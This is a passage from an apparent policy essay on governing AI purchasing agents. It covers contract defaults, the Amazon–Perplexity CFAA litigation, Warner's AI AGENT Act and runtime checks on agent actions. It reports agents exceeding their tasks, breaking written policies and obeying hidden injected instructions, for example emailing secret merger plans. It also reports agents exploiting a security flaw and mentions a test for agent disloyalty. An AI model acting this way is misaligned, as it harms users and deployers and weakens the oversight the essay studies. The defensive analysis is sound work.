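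For ordinary purchases, the best default is to hold the deployer to its agent's orders unless the seller knew or should have known that an order was a mistake, or the order exceeded a published limit that the seller could easily check. The deployer, which chose the agent and can restrict it, then bears most of the cost of mistakes. It is better to require human assent only for contracts such as loans and guarantees, where a mistake is hard to reverse and a short delay does little harm.

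Businesses that trade regularly can write their own rule. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a working draft for the European Law Institute, offer three definitions of an "unexpected outcome":

- An action outside the limits stated in the contract. The order for 1,000 boxes would qualify if the firm and the wholesaler had agreed a maximum of 500.
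- An action that the parties could not reasonably have expected. The order would probably not qualify, since the wholesaler ships such quantities every day.
- An action that departs from settings the user made in accordance with the contract. The order could qualify if the contract let the manager set the quantity at 100, even if the wholesaler never saw that setting.

The draft also gives options for dealing with an unexpected outcome. In one, the outcome does not bind the user. In another, the user is bound unless they object promptly. A third only lets the user ask the other side to release them, and a wholesaler with $4,000 at stake might refuse. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner intend these terms for parties that already have a framework contract or trade through the same platform. An agent that has just found a cheaper varnish maker would have no such contract or shared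 platform, so its first order would be governed by the default rule in law and any limits that the varnish maker can read in the agent's credential.

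## Deciding which computer systems agents may enter

Before the purchasing agent can order from a new varnish maker, it has to access the maker's website and probably open an account there. The furniture firm has agreed to this, but the varnish maker may object, because agents add traffic, ignore advertising and can be hard to tell from attackers. The law can leave the decision to the owner of the computer system, treat the user's permission as enough, or give agents a right of entry on certain conditions.

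### Leaving the decision to the system's owner

If owners decide which agents may enter their systems, they need a way to keep the others out. Desai and Riedl, who prefer software controls to legal penalties, argue that ordinary software already provides one. Programs cannot read each other's memory, even on the same machine. One program can get something from another only through an application programming interface (API), which specifies the requests the second program accepts and what it returns. A seller's API for orders might require a product number, a delivery address, card details and proof of the customer's identity. If any of these is missing, the seller's software rejects the order and returns an error.

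The developer of an AI agent has to list for the model which APIs exist and what information each one needs. This list goes in the system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see. The model then writes a request in the right format, and the software around it sends the request. In Desai and Riedl's example, the agent depends on other parties' systems at every stage of a purchase. A user asks for the best phonograph under $500. The agent queries several sellers' APIs, recommends one at $399 and waits for the user to agree. The seller's API then calls the bank's. If the user has set an alert for transactions above $250, the bank sends a warning, and the user can still contest the charge afterwards.

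Agency law relies on penalties, which some people will risk. Software that must report to its user, or show a seller the extent of its authority, has "little room to disobey", in Desai and Riedl's words.

This argument works best for agents that use APIs built for them, but many agents use ordinary web pages instead. The assistant in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). It can do this even if the seller has offered nothing for agents to use. As Desai and Riedl point out, a browser also uses an API to fetch a page, but that API answers any browser, whether a person or an agent is operating it. An agent whose only tools are "look at the screen", "click here"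 and "type this" can use nearly every website that a person can, so limiting an agent to a short list of tools may restrict it very little.

Limits that the seller's server applies to everyone, such as a maximum order quantity, still work. A limit that applies only to agents works only if the server can recognise agents. Neither kind stops an agent that finds a security flaw, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

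Desai and Riedl also cite the food delivery company Grubhub as evidence that intermediaries had to work with sellers even before AI agents. But the allegation they cite is that Grubhub added restaurants without permission, which led to late orders and complaints. So an intermediary can operate without the seller's cooperation, at least poorly and for a while, and a system owner who wants to keep agents out will sometimes need to go to court.

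### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use Amazon's store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to send a "user-agent string", a label attached to web requests, that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against computer misuse, and a similar Californian statute.

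In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity entered Amazon customers' password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reported. She ordered Perplexity to stay out of those accounts and destroy its copies of Amazon's data while Amazon's case against it continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal, according to Retail Insight Network.

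At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. He said much of the case "turns on the proper analogy" (Reuters, via Stockopedia). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit chose a different analogy and cancelled the injunction. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to AI agents.

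To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond it, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The judges based their decision on the word "accessed". According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), they took it to mean entering a computer system, which under the statute only a person can do. They described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026), so the user, not Perplexity, had entered Amazon's system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had urged the court to adopt this reading.

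The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability. Courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, which counted against Amazon.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse from its store.

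### Whether the user's permission is enough

The ruling helps companies that make agents, but it does not establish that a user's permission is enough. The judges decided who had entered Amazon's computers, but not whether customers may use an agent there against Amazon's wishes. In a footnote they preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service, and they left open whether Perplexity is liable on other grounds, such as tort. Amazon could still forbid agents in its terms and pursue the customers who use them.

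Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, sees no easy answer. If websites could restrict entry by contract, people would have to check whether they were allowed to visit each service or risk serious legal trouble. But Amazon had stated its wishes very clearly, and it is not obvious why the law should ignore them.

Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated RMG, a company whose software helped brokers buy up scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG relayed some of their requests through its own internet addresses to avoid being blocked. A company that helps its users this much may count as the one entering the computer system, and the Ninth Circuit did not say how much help that would take.

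This distinction could cause trouble for the furniture firm. If its agent works through a browser on the workshop's computer, the ruling suggests that the firm is entering the supplier's website. If a software company runs the same agent overnight on its own servers, using the firm's password, Tung's analogy of the key fits much better. The supplier receives the same orders and traffic and faces the same risk in both cases. A new statute should therefore not make the legality of entry depend on which computer sends the request.

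A statute could make the user's permission enough. It would have to limit that permission to things the user controls. The firm can let an agent into its own account, but it cannot consent to an agent reading other customers' orders or slowing the website down for them. Even within one account, an agent might look at 5,000 product pages in an evening when a manager would look at 50, and the supplier pays for the extra computing. The main attraction of granting access on conditions is that the conditions can deal with traffic, security and the agent's behaviour.

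### What the AI AGENT Act would require

Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) would regulate which computer systems agents may enter. Davis Wright Tremaine describes four components of the introduced bill: a right to delegate access to an agent, duties on platforms to accommodate agents, duties on the agents themselves, and registration with the FTC. The discussion draft from Warner's office gives the detailed terms.

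Under the draft, each user of a platform above the 50 million threshold could appoint one or more agents to shop, manage posts and messages, and change account settings "on the same terms as a user". The agent would have no greater access than its user. The platform would have to maintain an interface for agents, give competing providers the documentation within 120 days of enactment, and warn them of changes. If the platform's own agent had a special connection, the platform would have to offer competitors an equivalent one. It could set reasonable thresholds for the number of requests and charge for any excess in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access.

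When a provider registered, the FTC could accept the company's own statement that it complied and would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. An agent could apparently deal with users' accounts for almost six months before anyone checked that statement.

The agent's duties would include the following:

- It must safeguard the user's data and use it only to provide the service, never for advertising, profiling or sale.
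- It must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations.
- It must act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person.
- It must keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request.
- It must not pass its authority to an agent run by another organisation without the user's specific, revocable consent.

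Providers could not use their terms of service to escape these duties, and users could not waive them. For example, a provider could not rely on small print to let its agent favour a varnish maker that paid the provider a commission, at the customer's expense. Providers would have to take reasonable measures to make their agents comply, and the FTC could deregister them for violations.

The FTC could also recognise independent bodies to certify agents. No platform or provider could own such a body or supply most of its revenue. A certified agent would be presumed to comply with its duties unless evidence showed otherwise. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines, so a platform that wrongly shut out an agent with 100,000 users could be fined for 100,000 violations.

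The bill's gap for agents that control a user's browser matters more after the Ninth Circuit's ruling. A provider could prefer to gain access through the user's browser, because this may let it avoid registration, certification and a duty of loyalty.

### Goodman's objections

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, supports the aim of the bill but doubts that anyone can yet carry it out. In Tech Policy Press, Goodman argues that keeping an agent loyal, and verifying that it has stayed loyal, is technically very hard. Developers cannot yet reliably explain why an agent did something. When several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad result to the agent responsible.

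It is also hard to know what loyalty requires. A shopper may care about price, quality, status and ethics, and an agent may have to guess how to weigh them. If it picks an expensive varnish made by its provider's business partner, it may have been disloyal or made a plausible mistake about what the shopper wanted.

An auditor could detect some disloyalty without explaining any single choice. For example, the auditor could give an agent 1,000 shopping tasks, then repeat them with the names of two equally good sellers swapped. If the agent keeps choosing the provider's partner at a higher price, it has a bias, whatever the reason. This test would detect steady favouritism but would probably miss an agent that betrays its user once, in an unusual case. Certifiers could start with tests like this, and the law could leave harder judgments about loyalty until the methods exist. Goodman likewise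 thinks the bill could still work despite being premature, if institutions can push the technology forward.

However, Goodman doubts that the FTC is such an institution. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire the members of independent commissions. Goodman warns that some of the bill's provisions, especially registration, may depend on the FTC being more independent than it now is. An agency under political pressure could deregister the agent of a company the president dislikes, or overlook refusals by a platform the president favours. A right to challenge both kinds of decision in court would reduce this risk, though a startup might run out of money before it won.

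One encouraging precedent is the Federal Communications Commission's 1968 requirement that telephone monopolies let customers connect their own devices to the network. Goodman credits this and similar interventions with creating competition. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a closer precedent, requires the largest platforms to work with outside services, but it has been difficult to enforce against Apple and Meta.

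### Security and competition

Amazon argued that Perplexity had secretly entered private customer accounts and created security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep out shoppers' agents because the agents don't look at its advertising, according to InternetUA's *Компанія Amazon програла у суді справу про заборону інструментів ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story. Both could be right, because an owner's power to refuse agents protects customers from careless or hijacked software but also lets a dominant shop protect its advertising revenue and its own assistant.

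Warner's bill favours competition. According to its one-page summary, startups would be able to compete with the biggest technology companies on equal terms (Senator Mark Warner (2026)). But Davis Wright Tremaine warns that compulsory access might give attackers more ways into a platform. Under such a law, a platform might have to let a popular agent into a million people's accounts, and an attacker who hijacked the agent's provider could then reach them all.

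The three approaches distribute these risks differently. In the table, each approach is the only rule on entry, and the firm's agent is registered wherever it needs to be.

| Situation | Owner decides | User's permission is enough | AI AGENT Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's agent shops on a giant marketplace that dislikes agents | Marketplace may refuse | Agent may enter | Agent may enter unless the marketplace has a permitted reason to refuse |
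| The agent visits a small varnish maker that bans agents | Varnish maker may refuse | Agent may enter | Not covered |
| An agent poses as a person in a browser | Owner may refuse, if it can detect the agent | Agent may enter | No right of entry, but no clear ban |
| An agent makes far more requests than a person would | Owner may refuse | Agent may enter, whatever the cost to the owner | Platform may limit the requests or charge for them |
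| Agents break in without any user's account | No right of entry | No right of entry | No right of entry |

### Limiting the reasons for refusal

A law can keep much of the security benefit by letting a large platform refuse an agent only for stated security reasons. The draft AI AGENT Act comes close to this. A platform may refuse an agent if its provider has not registered, if it repeatedly facilitates fraud, or if its user has withdrawn consent. The platform may also set privacy and security standards where reasonably necessary to address a threat, but it must file them with the FTC, which publishes them. If it refuses an agent under those standards, it must report the reason to the FTC and tell the provider, which then has 14 days to fix the problem. The provider can appeal, and the FTC can restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported by the platform's evidence.

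The platform may keep the agent out during those 14 days, which is right because a platform under attack cannot wait for a hearing. But the draft sets no deadline for the FTC to decide an appeal, and a platform could keep a competitor out all year by finding a new fault every two weeks. A better rule would require the platform to give all its known reasons at once and the FTC to rule within, say, 30 days. If the FTC missed the deadline, access would resume unless the platform persuaded a court that the danger remained.

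"Security" is also a broad term, so one useful test would be whether the platform applies the same standard to its own agent. If Amazon refused outside agents because they store customers' passwords, it would have to show that its own assistant does not. The draft's published reports of refusals would make it easier to see whether a platform mostly turned away competitors. Restrictions should also be no broader than the risk. A platform can slow down an agent that sends too many requests, and it can still let one with a doubtful payment system compare prices.

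The law needs a separate provision to close the gap for agents that enter through a browser. It could apply the same duties to an agent however it enters, and let a platform turn away agents that do not identify themselves, provided the platform's special interface for agents works as well as its ordinary pages. Providers would then have a reason to identify their agents. Perplexity had no such reason when Amazon planned to block any agent that identified itself. If the interface were slow or left out half the products, the platform could no longer require agents to use it.

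Small websites should keep more freedom to refuse agents. The varnish maker cannot afford a special interface or a compliance officer, and the furniture firm can buy its varnish elsewhere. The varnish maker should still have to make its refusal clear, for example through a notice that software can read, so that the firm does not unknowingly break a rule buried in the terms of service. The 50 million threshold works reasonably well for shops, but it does not cover a supplier that dominates a small trade. A company that is the only maker of a part every furniture workshop needs can exclude the workshops' agents with fewer than 50 million customers.

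## Checking each action before it takes effect

When a supplier lets the furniture firm's agent log in, neither company has agreed to everything the agent might do next. In a runtime check, software outside the model compares each action the agent proposes with a policy before the action takes effect, then allows it, refuses it or holds it for a person to review. A bank that enforces a spending cap runs a simple version of this check, in which the policy is a single number.

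A simpler alternative is to put the policy in the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found that this cut violations from 286 to 122 in 300 risky test runs, with large differences between models. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 was given the policy but still made the forbidden call in about 13 to 15 per cent of the episodes designed to provoke one. An outside checker trained for this task let through about 8 per cent.

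### Turning a written policy into a check

The check sits between the agent's request, such as an order for 100 boxes of screws, and the software that carries it out.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) builds such checks from companies' written policies. A language model reads each clause and proposes a rule, using a fixed list of conditions that ordinary code can test. It does this five times, and the system keeps only the rules that appear in most rounds. For example, an airline's policy that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that blocks the flight-changing tool when the booking is in basic economy. Code then applies the rule without a model. When the agent asks to change a flight, the code looks up the cabin, and if it blocks the change, it returns the clause so that the agent can try something else. The code accepts facts only from the company's systems and the customer's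 own messages, so it ignores an agent's statement that the customer has agreed.

The translation can go badly wrong. A shop's policy required the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate customers, so the agent could never have served anyone. A phone company's instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment of overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught the first error with automatic tests of each rule's structure. They caught the second by testing the rule on old conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Without the structural tests, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

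A regulator who approves the written policy knows little about the check itself, so a law that requires runtime checks should also require deployers to file the coded rules and the results of running them on past activity.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Suppose the furniture firm lets its agent email suppliers and read customer records to see when each desk is due. The firm adds a rule that after reading customer records, the agent may not email anyone outside the firm unless a manager has approved the message.

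A list of forbidden single actions can't express this rule. On Monday the agent reads the stock list and emails a varnish maker, which the rule allows. On Tuesday it reads customer records and then emails the same varnish maker, which the rule forbids. A list has only one entry for "email a supplier", so it must either allow both emails or block both. Banning the agent from customer records would prevent the leak, but the agent could no longer plan purchases around deliveries. Scanning emails for names and addresses would miss a sentence such as "our client is the dentist opposite the station".

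Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a general form for such rules. Each policy is a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner. P is its path, the steps it has completed so far. s* is the proposed action, and Σ is the organisation's shared state, which records relevant facts about all its agents. The value of π is the probability that the action would violate the policy. For the firm's rule, π is 1 if s* is an outside email and P includes a read of customer records but no approval of the message. Otherwise it is 0. An ordinary access list is a special case that uses only A and the type of action. An instruction in the prompt does not fit this form, because it changes what the agent is likely to propose but does not evaluate what it proposes.

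The shared state, Σ, matters when a firm runs several agents. If one of the furniture firm's agents opens an account with a supplier, that account does not appear in the other four agents' paths, so only Σ can show that a second account would break the limit of one per customer.

Some policies return values between 0 and 1. Kaptein and colleagues' example for data leaks takes the most sensitive data the agent has read and divides its rating by the top of the scale. If customer addresses rate 6 out of 10, every later outside email scores 0.6. The engine then combines the scores of all policies:

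v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

The combined score v is meant to be the probability that the action violates at least one policy. Depending on v, the engine lets the action pass, pauses to give the agent a hint or consult a person, or blocks the action and ends the task. The formula is correct only if the policies are independent, so it counts a danger twice when two policies measure the same thing. Ten policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.40, which could stop an action that no single policy would stop.

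The framework is more useful for stating rules than for measuring risk. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and two of the three are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that builds such an engine. The framework's scores currently show how serious a concern is but not how often it is justified, because nobody has enough labelled records of agents' behaviour to calibrate the scores. Yes-or-no rules like the furniture firm's avoid this problem, and Kaptein and colleagues expect them to cover most of what organisations need.

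*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) implements rules of this kind in a system called FORGE, which keeps a graph of which events could have influenced which others. One rule blocks an email if it goes outside the organisation and depends on both untrusted material and secret data. FORGE passes the labels "untrusted" and "secret" along the graph. If one agent saves secret customer records to a file and a second agent reads the file, the second agent's email is also labelled secret.

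In five trials, Palumbo and colleagues tested agents on a document containing hidden instructions to email top-secret merger plans to an outsider. An agent with only a warning in its prompt sent the plans every time. With the rule applied, the agent never sent them, and it still completed a harmless email task in all five trials. However, the graph tracks everything the model has read, whether or not the model used it, so an innocent email written after a sensitive document also carries the label.

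### Violations prevented and work lost

Most of the measurements come from two benchmarks. In τ²-bench, simulated customers ask an airline's or shop's agent for changes, and the agent must follow a long written policy. AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads during ordinary tasks such as paying bills. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) instead used a small language model to check an agent's actions on websites.

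| Test | Violations or successful attacks | Useful work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service (Yu and colleagues) | 66.3% of changes before, 2.6% after | Tasks completed: 39.2% before, 47.6% after | About 3 microseconds per check |
| Retail service (Yu and colleagues) | 30.8% of changes before, 6.9% after | 52.4% before, 50.2% after | About the same |
| Banking with hidden instructions (Yu and colleagues) | 46.5% of attacks before, none after | 79.2% before, 70.8% after | About the same |
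| Workplace messaging with hidden instructions (Yu and colleagues) | 70.5% of attacks before, none after | 90.5% before, 14.3% after | About the same |
| All AgentDojo tasks (Palumbo and colleagues) | 14.1% of attacks before, 0.9% after | 83.7% before, 62.5% after | Average run: 5.9 seconds before, 7.7 after |
| Web tasks (*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*) | 72% of violating proposals blocked | Completed within policy: 10.2% before, 16.3% after | 27 milliseconds per check |

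Yu and colleagues obtained the 66.3 per cent figure with a small open-weight model, not a leading one. Palumbo and colleagues tested three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the check in place, the models' average success rate rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on retail tasks.

A check can help an agent complete more tasks, because a forbidden change often ruins the task. An agent may be unable to restore a booking it cancelled by mistake, but if the check refuses the cancellation, the agent can ask the customer for the missing confirmation. In Yu and colleagues' airline test, the agent completed more tasks with the check than without it, even though it made 116 changes instead of 353. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found the same effect with simple deterministic checks.

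The messaging result shows when a check blocks too much useful work. The rule let the agent act only on people, channels and links that the user had named. But if someone asks an agent to summarise an article a colleague posted, the agent has to find the link by reading messages, which is also how it would find an attacker's link. The purchasing agent has the same problem, because the firm uses it partly to find suppliers the manager has never heard of.

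A more precise rule can recover some of this work while letting slightly more attacks succeed, which is a good trade-off for most businesses. Palumbo and colleagues compared two rules on AgentDojo. The first blocked every consequential action once the agent had read anything untrusted, and the agent completed only 33.2 per cent of its ordinary tasks. The second checked where the particular recipient or target came from, and the agent completed 62.5 per cent. Attacks succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time under the first rule and 0.9 per cent under the second.

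Delay is a smaller problem. *AgentWall* (2026) reports that its coded check takes an average of 0.2 milliseconds per decision. A language model can take much longer to check an action. Yu and colleagues rebuilt a checker that reads the whole conversation before each change, and runs with it took 74 per cent longer than runs with their coded rules. But a purchasing agent can usually wait a few seconds, so a slow check is still practical if it is accurate.

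A check made before an action can't detect a change that happens during it. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), Qin, Luan and colleagues ran 1,000 randomised trials with simulated robots. Their system intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an action, robots without monitoring always continued unsafely, while robots with continuous monitoring did so in 22.2 per cent of cases. Rules for agents that control machinery should therefore require monitoring throughout the action as well as a check at the start.

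### Rules that resist coding

All these results measure compliance only with the clauses that somebody managed to turn into code. Yu and colleagues' compiler produced rules from only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retail policy's 12. One clause required the agent to list the details of a change before the customer agreed to it, and Yu and colleagues found no way for a machine to check that the agent had listed them.

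Even a plain sentence can have two meanings. The airline's policy required the customer's explicit confirmation before any change, which could mean a separate "yes" for each change or one "yes" for a batch of announced changes. The programmer had to choose between these meanings, which the people who wrote the policy had never needed to do. The unchecked agent broke the rules in 66.3 per cent of its changes under the first meaning and 36.8 per cent under the second.

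Words such as "reasonable", "fair" and "in good faith" are harder to turn into testable conditions because legislators leave them open so that judges can decide each case. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that nobody can break these terms down into well-defined factors. Senator Warner's bill would require agents to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and no compiler could turn that into a condition to test before each purchase.

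*Law at the Speed of AI* suggests leaving such duties in ordinary language and pairing them with a clause written in code about related conduct. A duty to negotiate in good faith, for instance, could come with a ban on citing a rival supplier's quote that does not appear in the agent's records. The ban would catch an invented quote but not an agent that drags out negotiations to exhaust the other side. A court would still have to judge any conduct the coded clause does not cover after it happens.

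A language model could apply the open-ended words directly, but it also makes mistakes. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 160 changes that their rules had already classified. The model and the rules disagreed 77 times over the coded clauses, and in 30 of those disagreements the model got facts in the transcript wrong. In four cases it decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. A language model may also give different answers when the inputs are the same. Kaptein and colleagues require a policy to give the same answer each time, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

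Coded clauses can also produce a bad outcome together even when each one is correct. In an example from *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a travel contract requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates to match, so the agent can satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proposes software that searches for such outcomes before anyone signs and asks the parties whether they meant to allow them.

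Some limits are mathematical. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) considers a gatekeeper that must decide in advance whether a program will ever take a forbidden action, such as opening a safe. If the program does open the safe, the gatekeeper can confirm this by running the program for long enough. But no finite set of rules can certify every program that never will. The gatekeeper can decide whether a program will open the safe within its first T steps, but an always-correct answer takes roughly as long as running those steps.

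This matters little for a purchasing agent, because the check only has to cover the next order, but a coding agent's next action may be to run a program it has just written. The practical answer is to run the program in a closed environment where each attempt to open a file or contact a website counts as a separate action.

### The cost of false alarms

A check with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and 0.1 per cent of them, or 100, break a rule. A check that catches 95 per cent of violations gives 95 true alerts and misses 5. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 99,900 actions, it adds 999 false alerts, so only about one alert in twelve is real. Reviewing all 1,094 alerts at three minutes each takes about 55 hours a day, the work of seven full-time reviewers.

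| Share of actions that break a rule | Lawful actions wrongly flagged | True alerts | Missed | False alerts | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 95 | 5 | 999 | 55 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 95 | 5 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 5% | 1% | 4,750 | 250 | 950 | 285 |

The reviewers' workload depends far more on the rate of false alarms than on the share of violations caught. If the check caught 99 per cent of violations instead of 95, it would stop four more violations and the workload would barely change. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of lawful actions instead of 1 per cent, the company would need about one reviewer instead of seven. A law that sets a minimum catch rate but ignores false alarms would push companies towards checks that flag almost everything.

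The 95 per cent figure is realistic for a well-coded policy. Yu and colleagues' rules would have blocked 97 per cent of the unchecked agent's violations on airline tasks and 81 per cent on retail tasks. The share of actions that break a rule is much less certain. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), agents violated at least one prohibition in 8.8 per cent of 2,640 trials, but each trial contained many actions, and the tasks were chosen because a prohibition applied. A company should measure its own rate before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

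The arithmetic also treats errors as random, an assumption that fits a language model better than it fits coded rules. A coded rule makes the same mistake whenever the same situation comes up. If 600 of the 999 false alerts come from one badly written rule, a programmer can remove them in an afternoon by fixing that rule.

### What human reviewers catch

Reviewers make errors too, and they make more as the number of alerts grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a check that sends a person five actions a day to review with one that sends five hundred. After three hundred harmless requests, the reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one out of habit.

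Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most prompts concern routine commands, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in an Anthropic test described by Hyrax, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The share they stopped fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 prompts. An automated checker stopped 89 per cent of the same commands, and its performance did not decline.

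Anthropic was using these figures to justify replacing manual approval with its own checker. Researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich tested that checker on vague instructions for tasks such as deleting old files and restarting services. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that 115 of 142 unsafe actions went through, and that the checker flagged about a fifth of the safe ones. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model. These results are compatible with Anthropic's figures, because recognising a destructive command is easier than deciding whether an unclear instruction authorised it.

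If reviewers of the 1,094 alerts performed like the people in Anthropic's test, they would spend 55 hours stopping 13 of the 95 true violations and approving the other 82. With the 5 that the check missed, 87 of 100 violations would take effect. Reviewers who knew that software had flagged every item would probably do better. Still, automatically refusing all flagged actions would stop 95 violations without any reviewers, though it would also refuse 1 per cent of lawful actions. Automatic refusal is the better default where agents can recover from a refusal, as they often did in the airline tests.

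Asking people to write their own rules does not solve the problem if most of the rules only require the agent to ask for approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), just 26 of 140 rules settled a decision in advance. Agents under these rules took 148 actions that went beyond their task, 133 of which users had approved when prompted. Banning all actions involving private data would have stopped all the overreach in that category without blocking any action the tasks required.

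What reviewers see also affects what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run "setup.py" does not show what the script contains.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), showing reviewers the agent's earlier actions accounted for most of the reduction in unsafe approvals. Adding a plain statement of what the action would bring about seemed to reduce them further and speed up decisions, though the estimates were uncertain. However, reviewers may trust a confidently worded summary that is wrong. Half the requests in the study were malicious, so its reviewers had more reason to be alert than reviewers whose alerts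 are nearly all false alarms.

People also seem to examine a plan more carefully than a single step. Hyrax reported that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which the user approves a whole plan at once. The furniture firm's manager could approve a week's purchasing plan on Monday, and coded rules could block any order outside it. The manager would then review only exceptions that are costly or hard to reverse. If those made up 5 per cent of the 1,094 alerts, review would take less than three hours a day.

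A law that requires human approval should also require that the approver can stop the action. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) separates approvals that pause an agent before it acts from reviews of evidence that arrives afterwards. A company's files can list both as "reviewed", but only the pause can prevent a payment.

### Who should run the check

The deployer knows the most because it can see the context of each action. The furniture firm can see what its manager asked for, what the agent has read and what its other agents are doing, so only the firm can enforce its rule on customer data. It has good reason to prevent mistakes that cost it money, but much less reason to prevent false accounts that save it 20 per cent at a supplier's expense. A manager in a hurry may also loosen a rule that keeps interrupting the work.

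Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that checks are weakest inside the agent's own program, because the same team changes the check and the agent under the same deadlines, and one fault can disable both. They may have an interest in this conclusion, since they work for Aurite AI, which is piloting an external check. But the market access rule similarly prevents customers from controlling the limits their broker sets.

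A separate check can also fail. Where regulation requires a guarantee, Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping the agents the only acceptable default when that happens. A check that works 99.9 per cent of the time would then stop every agent for almost nine hours a year.

A cloud host could check the agents of thousands of deployers at once, so a regulator would have few companies to supervise. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a platform called Omega that checks agents' tool requests against a policy and returns the reason for any refusal, which helps the agent adapt. A host might also notice hundreds of agents from different customers contacting the same website. But the host would not know whether the furniture firm's manager approved an order. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that an ordinary network gateway can permit access to a payment service without any information about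 which payments the agent will make. To judge the payments, the host would have to read its customers' business data. The host also earns money from busy agents, so it may be reluctant to block them. It has no control over an agent that runs on the workshop's own computer.

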